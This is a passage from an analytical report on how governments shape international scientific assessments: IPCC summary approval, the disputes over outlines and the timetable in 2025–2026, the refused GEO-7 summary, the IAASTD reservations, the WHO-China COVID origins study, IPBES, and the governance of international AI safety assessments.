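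The underlying report also limits the damage governments can do, because it kept the figures deleted in Berlin, but few ministers or journalists will look for them there.

Approval also does less for understanding than its defenders hope. The IPCC involves governments partly to win their support, but officials' work on a summary does not by itself inform their parliament. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) reports a basic gap in what legislators know in the UK, whose government takes part in the approval.

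### Would experts do better alone?

Critics argue that people with a stake in what a summary says should not be the ones to approve it. Robert Stavins, who had spent five years leading a chapter on international cooperation, raised the question after Berlin in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He later told Inside Climate News that delegates had been asked to validate text on the matters they were negotiating, which "may just have been an impossible task". Others complain that approval reduces findings to generalities, a criticism De Pryck also discusses.

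The simplest alternative is to treat the summary like the underlying report. Governments would comment in writing, the authors would decide what to change, and the plenary would accept the result as a whole. This would have kept the Berlin figures in the summary. It would also have removed the authors' chance to explain their findings to delegates in person, and made the summary easier for governments to disown.

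Stavins's objection applies much more strongly to some subjects than to others. Delegates negotiating a climate treaty have a direct interest in how a summary groups countries or describes international agreements, but they have less to gain from changing a measured temperature. This suggests lighter approval for the most contested policy topics, though governments would probably resist giving up control over those topics. Stavins and Chan proposed more modest changes in a joint paper with colleagues, including more contact between authors and governments before the session.

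Designers of newer panels have mostly started from the IPCC's model. Hughes and colleagues studied it for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, which arises when microbes stop responding to drugs. They conclude that those who must act on the findings should help produce them, while accepting that this brings politics into the assessment. Their remedies include a rule against policy prescription, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. They also want poorer countries to get enough support to participate meaningfully.

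Their advice draws on years of research and on interviews and roundtables with people who know the IPCC well. They invited 28 IPCC participants and researchers, 14 of whom took part. People who have given years to an institution can describe its faults in detail but may be less inclined to question whether it should exist in its present form.

### How often, in which direction and on which subjects

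The 886 revisions can be used to estimate roughly how often the plenary changed what a summary conveys. If revisions to emphasis, balance or degree of qualification are the most likely to change meaning, then 67 to 133 of the 288 plenary revisions may have done so, or about a quarter to nearly half. Many of these will have been harmless, and some revisions in other categories may also have changed the meaning. The estimate comes from a single session in which little was deleted, so it cannot be applied to Berlin.

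Nobody has measured whether governments' changes mostly weaken or strengthen the findings across a whole summary. In the documented disputes, governments more often made findings vaguer or removed them than made them stronger, but observers record the disputes that attract attention, so these may not be representative. Most written requests for changes to the 2022 summary failed before the plenary began.

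The evidence is clearest that the effect of approval depends on the subject. In the fifth assessment, passages on observed warming and cumulative emissions grew longer during approval, and the 2013 plenary kept the carbon budget even though large emitters opposed it. The large cuts were to the figures showing which groups of countries emit most, the section on international cooperation and one of the two boxes on dangerous climate change. Governments were negotiating the same questions for the Paris Agreement at the time.

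## Control of the outline, the timetable and the budget

The cuts and additions counted so far were all made to text that scientists had already written. Governments can also affect a report years earlier, because their plenary decides which topics it covers, when it appears and how much money it gets. These decisions don't change any findings, but a finding published after the negotiation it was meant to inform has little effect on that negotiation.

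### The outlines agreed in Hangzhou

The IPCC's member governments met in Hangzhou, China, from 24 February to 1 March 2025 to agree on outlines for the three Working Group reports of the seventh cycle. An outline lists chapter titles with a few bullet points under each. Sweden, Luxembourg and Ukraine asked delegates not to negotiate one of the outlines line by line, and Norway pointed out that the procedures require only "agreement" on an outline. Skea later told Carbon Brief that the talks "had some of the quality of an approval session".

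Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an environmental scientist and IPCC vice-chair, wrote on LinkedIn that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted key terms in the working documents. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), a Hungarian news report, gives her examples as "Paris Agreement", "fossil fuels" and "NDCs" (countries' climate pledges). *Delays and Disagreements* (Merner, 2025), written by an observer, also describes a weakening of scientific language. These are participants' impressions, though a vice-chair is well placed to compare successive drafts.

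The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that Saudi Arabia asked to remove "and their causes" from the titles of two chapters in Working Group I's outline, one on large-scale changes in the climate and one on regional changes and extremes. Sweden objected to the change to the first title, and both titles kept the phrase.

The dispute over tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, lasted four days. Saudi Arabia said the concept needed more research before the IPCC assessed it, and India objected to singling it out. The co-chairs answered that the literature had grown quickly and that many of the experts who drafted the outline considered the topic important. After a huddle, the chapter title referred to "critical thresholds, including tipping points", with a footnote defining the term.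 The title also described high-impact events as "low-likelihood", close to wording India had proposed.

The co-chairs wanted each chapter to include a plain-language overview for readers such as local authorities and companies. Twenty governments, including China, supported a revised outline with these overviews. Saudi Arabia, India, Algeria and Russia opposed the overviews, and India argued that governments would have to approve any such text line by line. A huddle deleted them and encouraged the authors to write clear executive summaries instead.

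Other governments tried to keep topics or words out. Brazil, Panama, Jamaica, Vanuatu, the Bahamas and Nepal asked to delete a bullet point on solar radiation modification (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), but it stayed. Germany wanted to remove the word "equitable" from the outline of a chapter on losses and damages because it considered the word normative. China questioned whether that chapter was needed.

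European governments supported the largest exclusion. The IPCC also writes the methods that countries use to report their emissions, and it was planning a volume on removing carbon dioxide directly from seawater and other waterbodies. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the volume, but France, Germany, Belgium, Norway, Chile, India and others objected that the technology was immature and its effects poorly understood. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, said that experts at the scoping meeting had considered reliable measurement in open water impossible. Takeshi Enoki, co-chair of the task force responsible, replied that the method met all six selection criteria. Eight months later, in Lima, governments dropped the volume and agreed to an expert meeting instead. Several governments that usually defend the authors' draft had overridden this one, for reasons that may well have been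 sound.

Governments at Hangzhou also bargained with unusual openness over admitting observers. The United Kingdom objected to the Gas Exporting Countries Forum, and Saudi Arabia replied that it would then object to the other 16 applicants. The United Kingdom gave way, and the plenary admitted all 17.

It is unclear how much an outline constrains a report. Winston Chow, a co-chair of Working Group II, told Saudi Arabia that outlines guide the authors without influencing their findings, and authors can discuss tipping points whatever the chapter is called. The outline may matter more when governments approve the summary. In Incheon, the EU relied on the 2016 outline to defend the comparison of national pledges with the 1.5°C limit. Authors will find it harder to defend a term this way if governments have removed it from the outline.

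### Why the date became a dispute

Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The first stocktake informed the national climate goals for 2035. It ended in December 2023 at COP28, which called on countries to move away from fossil fuels. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had taken part in the stocktake's workshops and pushed back on countries' arguments. The second stocktake ends at COP33 in November 2028. A task group set up to align the IPCC's cycle with the stocktake finished in 2020 without a solution that governments accepted.

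In the first six cycles, governments agreed on a timetable 7 to 23 months after the start, according to a table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still had no timetable almost three and a half years later.

In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed that the synthesis report would appear by late 2029, after the three Working Group reports, but set no dates for those three. People familiar with the talks told Hindustan Times that developed countries, led by the United States, had pushed for a shorter schedule (*IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*). India and other developing countries objected that a quick cycle would miss new research from their scientists.

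In Sofia in July 2024, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and South Africa, backed by Kenya, opposed a faster IPCC timetable, according to three sources quoted in Changemakr Asia's *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash*. Adão Soares Barbosa, who represents Timor-Leste, blamed "strong polarisation in the room" for the failure to agree.

At the February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, the scientific leaders of the Working Groups proposed a schedule that would finish in time for the stocktake. The European Union and many of its members supported it, as did Chad, Malawi, Nepal, Chile, Türkiye and Jamaica, which also spoke for small islands whose delegates had left. India proposed later dates, supported by Saudi Arabia and South Africa. An offer made in a huddle would have added a month or two, which India and South Africa considered too little. The meeting ended more than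 30 hours late, and Australia noted that it was the only South-West Pacific country still there. Governments agreed on the outlines and a call for authors but put off a decision on the schedule. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that one scientist said it would be hard to accept a nomination without knowing when the work would fall.

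In Lima in October 2025, the co-chairs presented a schedule, then a revised one with longer review periods and later approval sessions. Grenada called it a "compromise of a compromise". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) describes both sides as entrenched. Governments decided to plan one year at a time, which Skea had called the "worst option" earlier that week.

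Skea left the timetable off the agenda for the March 2026 session in Bangkok because he saw no sign of flexibility. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Kenya and others insisted on adding it, although some governments had stayed away because it was not listed. A huddle then proposed a task group to prepare a decision. Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted this, but France, the Netherlands, Chile, Colombia, the Cook Islands and others refused. Many developing countries objected when Skea suggested postponing the discussion, and the session ended without agreement on how to reach a decision. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an article on the session, also describes a proposal by Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and a few others to write into the procedures that "external factors" should not affect the timing of reports. That would have settled the dispute in their favour for later cycles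 as well.

In Addis Ababa on 12–16 October 2026, delegates again ran out of time, and many from small delegations had to catch flights home. In Hangzhou, the remaining governments had taken the final decisions without those who had left. This time Skea suspended the session, and the least developed countries' negotiating group supported him. Nearly 120 of the cycle's 664 authors said in an open letter that they would keep working.

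### The options in Addis Ababa

The Addis Ababa contact group ended with four timetables. Skea had counted four proposals earlier in the year, two that would deliver all three reports before the stocktake ended and two that would leave the reports on adaptation and on cutting emissions until 2029. The Addis Ababa options divided along the same line. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus preferred 2029 for those two reports, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026).

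Three schedules that governments considered in 2025 illustrate this. The months shown are when governments would meet to approve each report.

| Schedule | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | Working Group III (cutting emissions) | In time for the stocktake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs' first proposal in Lima | May 2028 | June 2028 | July 2028 | All three |
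| Co-chairs' revised proposal in Lima | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| India's proposal in Hangzhou | July 2028 | December 2028 | April 2029 | Working Group I only |

Even the faster schedules would deliver reports late for the stocktake. Its technical phase, when experts examine the evidence, runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Under the revised Lima proposal, only the physical science report would arrive during that phase. The other two could inform only the political talks that follow, and Working Group III's report would come out about two months before COP33. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate convention's secretariat, expects some governments to say that such a long report has come too late to consider.

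### The case for a later timetable

Governments that want more time argue that a fast schedule favours rich countries. In Lima, Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser". Authors assess only research published before a cut-off date, and scientists in poorer countries often take longer to publish because they have less money and support. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's official contact for the IPCC, said the schedule left developing countries too little time to do and publish research. These countries' ministries also have fewer people to read the drafts, and reviews of different reports would overlap.

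They also question whether the stocktake should determine the IPCC's timetable. Saudi Arabia argues that the IPCC "serves a broader mandate", and Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India, called it "short-sighted" to judge the IPCC's work by its contribution to the 2028 talks. Under its rules, the IPCC does not have to match its timetable to the stocktake's, but, as Skea pointed out, it should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings "to the extent possible".

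India objects to calling its preferred dates a delay, and earlier cycles partly support its objection. Under the revised Lima proposal, the last Working Group report would come about five years and two months after the cycle began. India's schedule would take about five years and nine months, which is still less than the six years taken in the fifth cycle and the six and a half in the sixth. But the fourth cycle took only five years and one month, so the faster schedule has a precedent. Luxembourg and Saint Kitts and Nevis add that the sixth cycle is a poor comparison because the pandemic interrupted it and it included three special reports, while the seventh has one.

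### The case for 2028

The European, island and least developed states want the findings available for the stocktake, when governments review their progress. The Netherlands said in Bangkok that delivering the reports after the stocktake would "significantly lower" their relevance. The least developed countries call delay a "betrayal" of vulnerable countries, because the two later reports cover adaptation, losses and damages, and finance.

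Critics' best evidence against the capacity argument comes from Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office. She noted that small island states and many of the least developed countries had not raised capacity concerns, though they have even less capacity than the governments that did. She considered some of those governments' complaints genuine, including those about equity in climate models, but suspected that their practical objections, which "could be overcome", were covering for reasons they did not state.

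Three delegates told Climate Home News that China and some richer developing countries feared the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions, according to a report reposted by Changemakr Asia. The delegates were anonymous and on the other side of the dispute. Their explanation fits the Saudi and Russian record in Incheon and Katowice, but it fits Kenya's position much less well. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", and that there were also legitimate points about inclusion.

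Developing countries are split between the two camps. Kenya sides with Russia and Saudi Arabia, while Nepal, Malawi and Chad have backed the same schedule as the European Union. In Bangkok, Yemen, one of the least developed countries, supported a Saudi proposal for later dates, but in Addis Ababa it asked delegates to discuss every option. Zambia thought that 2028 was achievable if government reviews did not overlap, developing countries received guaranteed support and delegates had briefings before each session. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo made similar points. India's government wants a later date for the adaptation report, but Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* reports that Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist and vice-chair of Working Group II, said developing countries would benefit from having it before COP33.

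Zambia's conditions would meet most of the stated objections, so the response to them will help show how far those objections explain the deadlock. Concessions so far have been smaller. The revised Lima schedule moved the last approval session back by two months and lengthened the reviews, but it kept the overlaps between them. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, defended the overlap as intentional, saying that experts could read two drafts side by side.

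If the reports miss the stocktake, De Pryck expects governments to use other scientific sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual emissions gap reports and International Energy Agency updates. Hare worries that weaker sources would also gain influence. Governments could dismiss any of these sources more easily than a summary they had approved. Goldberg doubts that earlier reports would change governments' underlying interests, but he thinks they would increase the pressure for a stronger outcome.

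### The American withdrawal and the trust fund

The United States sent nobody to Hangzhou, its first absence in the IPCC's history. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the country out of 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Under President Joe Biden, it had led the push for a shorter cycle in Istanbul. Its departure removed that support, and also a possible opponent of the findings, since the first Trump administration had refused to "welcome" the 2018 report on 1.5°C.

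The IPCC pays for its meetings, and for the participation of scientists and officials from developing countries, out of a trust fund that relies on voluntary contributions. The United States has provided 30% of all direct contributions since 1988, and under Biden it gave an average of 1.7 million dollars a year. In the first half of 2025 the United States gave nothing. The fund started that year with 17.8 million Swiss francs, and in those six months it received 1.2 million and spent 2.9 million.

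By October 2026 annual contributions to the IPCC were 3.5 million francs. Skea said that it needed more than 5.8 million a year, sharp spending cuts, or a combination of the two. The American share would not close that gap, and the deficits began in 2024, before the American withdrawal. Skea had been calmer in the spring, when he recalled that other countries had stepped in during Trump's first term. Sweden has promised to raise its contribution by 150%.

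A shortage of money reduces the inclusiveness that both camps say they want. The most severe savings plan presented in Bangkok would have moved all meetings online and suspended many activities. In Addis Ababa, delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which could have raised the cost of finishing the cycle by up to a quarter. A second representative would have helped the small delegations that the camp favoring a slower timetable says it is protecting. Governments did not adopt the proposal because they had not agreed on the budget or the timetable.

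### How the budget became a bargaining tool

The budget depends on the timetable because a year with several author meetings and approval sessions costs more than one with few or none. In Hangzhou, India worried that approving forecasts for later years would suggest that governments had accepted the dates they were based on. The plenary approved the 2025 budget but only took note of the figures for 2026 and 2027.

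The link between the budget and the timetable also gives leverage to any government that dislikes the proposed dates. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia warned that leaving the timetable until the next session could mean that "the budget would not be approved". In Addis Ababa, India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget before the work plan, and Russia suggested suspending the budget talks until governments had dealt with the plan. The session ended with neither a work plan nor a budget. Without a budget for 2027 the IPCC risked having to stop work, so the side that wanted reports sooner had more to lose from the impasse.

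Skea had said that governments needed to choose a timetable by the end of 2026, because the competing schedules call for different meetings during 2027. The suspended session resumed online on 1 December, shortly after the same dispute at the Antalya climate conference, and ended in the early hours of 4 December. Governments agreed on the 2027 budget, which lets work continue on all the planned reports (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They deferred the decision on the timetable to the March 2027 plenary in Singapore.

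The compromise removed the threat of a shutdown by leaving out part of what the faster schedules need. UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, which relays Climate Home News, reports that governments also postponed funding for some of the key meetings that the main reports depend on. Authors can keep drafting, but the 2028 schedules have little slack and each postponement reduces it, while a government that prefers 2029 loses nothing by waiting. In Singapore, governments will have to deal with both the timetable and the special report on cities.

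## Assessments outside the IPCC: a refused summary, formal reservations and withheld data

Governments have never refused outright to approve a summary of one of the IPCC's main assessment reports, but in 2025 they refused to approve the summary of an assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. In 2008, three governments recorded objections to an agricultural assessment but let the text stand. Investigators of the origins of COVID-19 had a more basic problem, because China held most of the evidence they needed.

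### Nairobi, October 2025: no summary at all

UNEP's main assessment is the Global Environment Outlook, which covers climate, biodiversity, land and pollution together. Earlier editions came with a summary for policymakers that governments had negotiated line by line. For the sixth, delegates from 95 countries began work in Nairobi on 21 January 2019 and agreed on the text on 24 January, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–24 January 2019* (2019).

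The seventh edition, GEO-7, was the work of 287 experts from 82 countries. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* lists stages similar to the IPCC's. Governments commented on drafts of the summary in two rounds, the first from November 2024 to January 2025 and the second from August to October 2025. Delegates then met in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October but failed to approve the summary.

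AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025), which draws on minutes of the meeting, gives the best account of the objections. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries, which AFP does not name, disagreed with wording on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* reports that the summary needed consensus and that the scientists would not change their findings. That article, which relays other outlets' reports, also lists Russia and Iran as objectors.

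The United States had not attended the earlier meetings. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, told AFP that the US delegation was "quite quiet" and spoke only at the end, to oppose the text. Under a consensus rule, a government that skipped the drafting has the same power to block a text as one that worked on it for a year. But Saudi Arabia and others had already objected, so the summary might well have failed even without US opposition.

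The European Union, the United Kingdom and several other governments complained of "diversion attempts" as the talks closed, without naming anyone. Andersen called the outcome regrettable and hoped it would not set a precedent, but she defended governments' right to dissent.

GEO-7 was also easier to accuse of policy prescription than its predecessors. Henri Rueff, one of its coordinating lead authors, told Allheilig in *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* that earlier editions mainly documented environmental problems, while GEO-7 concentrates on solutions, including changes to economic and financial systems. A government can accept that land is degrading and still object to being told how to reform its subsidies. But this focus should not have surprised the objectors, because the scoping document from October 2022 had called for "solutions pathways" with practical steps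 for policymakers.

### What the refusal cost

UNEP launched *Global Environment Outlook 7* on 9 December 2025. The report runs to some 1,240 pages, by IISD's count, and its scientific findings remained intact. An executive summary written by its authors replaced the missing summary. One of the executive summary's key messages is to phase out and repurpose harmful subsidies worth about 1.5 trillion dollars a year in energy, food and mining. The October meeting had broken down over several subjects, including harmful subsidies.

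By refusing the whole GEO-7 summary, the objecting governments gave up the chance to soften it. In Berlin in 2014, governments that disliked the income groups got them removed from the summary. The GEO-7 objectors had no such control over the version the authors published instead, which may well be blunter than anything a plenary would have approved.

However, no government has endorsed the authors' version. Rueff argues that findings without endorsement "lose the political legitimacy needed to drive collective action". He also says the consensus rule lets a few delegations block a text on procedural grounds, without having to dispute the evidence.

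The missing endorsement became an issue within weeks, when the UN Environment Assembly, in which all UN member states set UNEP's direction, met in Nairobi in December. Several delegations objected to mentioning GEO-7 in a decision on the agenda for the Assembly's next session because governments had not approved the report's summary. Others wanted to keep the mention to show policymakers that the report was important, but delegates deleted it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) gives this account in its detailed section, although its introduction places the deletion in a different decision, on UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029.

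The governments that refused to welcome the IPCC's report in Katowice had already approved its summary. The objectors in Nairobi had no such contradiction to explain. They could cite the lack of approval as a neutral fact, although some of them may have caused it.

Ministers still welcomed the launch of GEO-7 in their declaration, and Switzerland, speaking for 58 states, regretted the challenges to the scientific work on the report and its summary. Iran maintained a reservation about the report. The United States dissociated itself from every decision and resolution of the session and from the ministers' declaration, so its position on GEO-7 was part of a much wider rejection.

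### Johannesburg, April 2008: dissent on the record

Robert Watson, a British scientist and one of GEO-7's four co-chairs, had directed an earlier assessment that handled disagreement differently, the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD). The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it, and about 400 experts examined how research and farming knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty without exhausting soil and water. Governments shared oversight equally with non-governmental members, who included companies, farmers' groups and campaigners.

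The authors were cautious about genetically modified crops and about opening poor countries' farm markets quickly. Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest producers of such crops, left the project before it ended. Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the results.

The published synthesis report, *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), lists 58 governments that approved its executive summary and three that did not fully approve it: Australia, Canada and the United States. All three praised the exercise and explained their reservations in an annex. The United States had "specific and substantive concerns" about each report. Australia could not agree with all the assertions and options. Canada thought some assertions needed more balanced and objective analysis.

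Governments could also object to single passages. China approved the summary as a whole, but a footnote records that China and the United States did not consider the section on biotechnology balanced or comprehensive.

Open dissent of this kind leaves the contested sentence in place. Readers can see what the experts concluded and who objected, in this case three rich countries that export a great deal of food. When a sentence is silently diluted, readers have no reason to suspect that a stronger one existed. Naming the objectors also gives them a reason to explain themselves, which a delegation in a closed huddle does not have to do.

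Formal reservations have limits. These were short, and Australia's did not say which assertions it rejected, so nobody could check its objections against the evidence. The governments still bargained quietly as well as dissenting openly. Canada said in its statement that "a process of compromise" had considerably improved the text, so the version the three governments declined to endorse had already moved in their direction.

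Australia, Canada and the United States were also important to the assessment's aims because they fund much agricultural research and have influence in trade talks. Their reservations gave them a ready answer to anyone who cited the summary against them. When an assessment keeps its findings by letting governments opt out, it loses some of the commitment that approval is supposed to secure.

If the Nairobi meeting had used this method in 2025, GEO-7 would probably have had an approved summary with a list of dissenters. The governments that supported the summary could then have cited it. The threat of being named would not have changed the position of the United States, which publicly dissociated itself from the whole Assembly six weeks later.

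### Wuhan, 2021: a study that depended on China's data

A hostile government can obstruct an investigation of a particular event more easily than an assessment of published research, because the evidence may exist only in that country, while the research is already public.

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it to help identify the source of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Under terms that WHO agreed with China, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and an international team would review those studies and plan further work with the Chinese scientists. The joint team had 17 international and 17 Chinese experts. The international members were in China from 14 January to 10 February 2021 and spent the first two weeks in quarantine.

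The team's report, *WHO-convened Global Study of Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), appeared on 30 March. It rated four explanations:

- The virus passed from its original animal host to people through another animal: likely to very likely.
- It passed directly from the original host to people: possible to likely.
- It arrived on frozen food: possible.
- It escaped from a laboratory: extremely unlikely.

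The Chinese experts made up half the team and had to agree to the text, although no plenary of governments edited these ratings. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, told the Danish broadcaster TV2 in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had accepted a passage on the laboratory hypothesis only on condition that the report recommend no specific studies of that hypothesis.

Dominic Dwyer, an Australian infectious-disease specialist on the team, told Reuters in February 2021 that the team had asked for the raw data on 174 early cases in Wuhan and had received only a summary. Raw records list each patient separately, with details such as the date of the first symptoms and possible contacts. Outsiders can use these records to check whether the earliest cases share a source or whether the investigators missed any cases.

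Chinese researchers looked for earlier COVID-19 infections by screening about 76,000 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019. They identified 92 patients who might have had the disease and, after tests and further review, concluded that none had. That conclusion depends heavily on the rules used to select the 92, and someone who has only the totals cannot check whether it would hold under looser rules.

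Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, said on the day of publication that the experts had reported difficulty getting raw data. He did not think the team had examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, said in a joint statement that the study had been significantly delayed and lacked access to complete, original data and samples.

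China denies that it withheld data. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said that the team's Chinese and international members had seen the same data in Wuhan, and that Chinese law did not allow some of it to be copied or taken abroad. Peter Daszak, an international member whose organisation had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, also disputed the criticism and said that the team had gained access to important new data. In an April 2025 white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing*, the Chinese government said that it had shared information openly and done its part in the search for the virus's origins. It wanted the next stage of the search to look at other countries, especially the United States.

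Liang and Dwyer may both have described the visit accurately, since experts can look at a database in a meeting room and still be unable to analyse it. Patient privacy is a legitimate concern, but health researchers routinely protect it by removing names. Privacy therefore explains limits on copying the data better than it explains why no anonymised file was shared in four years.

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of its study of the origins of COVID-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said that China could not accept the plan. In early 2023 foreign scientists came across genetic data on an international database from samples that Chinese researchers had collected in early 2020 at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Some samples that contained the virus also contained genetic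 material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This does not prove that the animals were infected, but it is relevant to the leading hypothesis, that the virus spread to people from animals. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that China should have shared the data three years earlier.

WHO had by then replaced the joint team with a standing panel of its own, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In June 2025 SAGO reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It lacked the information to investigate or exclude a laboratory accident. WHO said that China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions in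 the city's laboratories. The group was divided by the end, with one member resigning that week and three others asking for their names to be removed from the report.

The missing data left the laboratory hypothesis formally more open in 2025 than in 2021, the opposite of what China wanted. Withholding evidence can keep experts from reaching a firm conclusion, but it does not let a state choose their conclusion. Outsiders also cannot infer from the withholding what the evidence contains, because a government might hold back records that would incriminate it or records that would merely embarrass its officials.

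### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), set up in 2012, is the IPCC's closest counterpart. It approves its summaries in much the same way and has had similar trouble. *Science or politics first* (Petersmann, 2025) describes its December 2024 plenary in Windhoek, Namibia, which Petersmann attended as a writer for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

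Delegates had two summaries to approve. The first, on the links among biodiversity, water, food and health, took twice the scheduled time. The hardest passages dealt with food production, trade and the spread of farmland. The authors kept the text consistent with the evidence, but many participants complained that added caveats had made the findings less clear. After a heated debate, climate change was the only one of the report's five subjects missing from the title.

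The second summary, on the deep social and economic changes needed to halt biodiversity loss, passed smoothly through its working group, although it discussed inequality and domination over people and nature. In the final plenary, a one-person delegation insisted on changes, explaining that they could not have attended both working groups at once. The objection was fair, but it reopened a text that everyone else had settled, and many of those present worried about the damage to trust in the authors and the working groups.

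IPBES and the IPCC have produced one formal work together, a scientific report from an online workshop on biodiversity and climate change held in December 2020. Petersmann considers it less authoritative than a full assessment because neither plenary approved it. GEO-7 now has the same weakness, although governments had planned to approve a summary of it.

The table compares these bodies with the IPCC. Governments had no vote in the two studies of the virus's origins, so the default outcome for those studies is what happens when the experts lack the evidence they need.

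| Body | Who writes | Who approves | Default outcome | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Volunteer experts whom the Bureau selects | Member governments, line by line for the summary | The disputed passage usually goes, though the rules also allow a recorded objection | Vaguer sentences, deleted figures, and a timetable that governments have failed to agree on since January 2024 |
| IPBES | Experts | Member governments, line by line for the summary | Delegates keep negotiating, often until caveats satisfy the objectors | Findings that caveats made less clear, and late changes for a single delegation |
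| UNEP, for GEO-7 | 287 experts | Governments, by consensus for the summary | The report appears without a summary for policymakers | Governments refused the summary, and some then cited its absence against the report |
| IAASTD | About 400 experts | Governments, with the option of recording reservations | The text stands and the annex names the objectors | Three influential governments withheld full approval |
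| WHO-China joint study, 2021 | 17 international and 17 Chinese experts | The joint team; no government vote | The team rates each hypothesis on the evidence it has | The international experts could not analyse the raw data independently |
| SAGO, 2025 | Independent experts whom WHO appoints | The group itself; no government vote | Hypotheses that the group cannot test stay open | China did not supply the information that WHO requested |

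## Who controls the international assessments of AI

Two international bodies assess the capabilities and risks of AI. Governments do not have to approve the wording of either body's reports, as they do for the IPCC's summaries, but they have other means of control. They decided to create both assessments and have a say in who takes part. At the UN, they also limited what the panel may study and can decide whether it continues.

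### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gets its mandate from the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The second edition appeared in February 2026.

Governments give the mandate and nominate advisers, who can comment on the work. But Bengio has final responsibility for the text and no government approves it, so an adviser who objects to a sentence has to persuade him and his fellow writers. A government that still dislikes the result can withhold its public support, but it cannot block a well-founded warning or force the writers to correct a mistake.

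The report also has senior advisers who take part as experts. One of them, Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office, said at a public session on 20 February 2026 that the report keeps to the evidence and deliberately avoids prescribing policy, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio suggested adding policy options and their likely consequences, without recommending any. In an IPCC plenary, delegates would probably attack such a section as policy-prescriptive. Governments could also object to it in the AI report, but they could not delete it.

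At the same session Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, explained why a state that does not build the most advanced AI wants a say in its safety. Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, but it runs a large airport and has to care how safely other countries build them.

### How governments designed the UN panel

In September 2024 the UN's member states agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference for governments and others. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details. Their opening draft of 19 March 2025 proposed a panel of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a separate advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly, as CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports. Governments went through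 this draft in five readings between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

The next draft, from mid-May, gave governments a larger role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a new "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give input. It would also elect ten government nominees to the committee that appointed the panel. This was the closest the negotiations came to the IPCC's structure, although the plenary's listed functions did not include approving reports.

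The draft of 4 June no longer included the plenary. The adopted terms, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provide only for the panel's co-chairs to update the Assembly on their work and "hear views" up to twice a year. The panel has no duty to act on those views.

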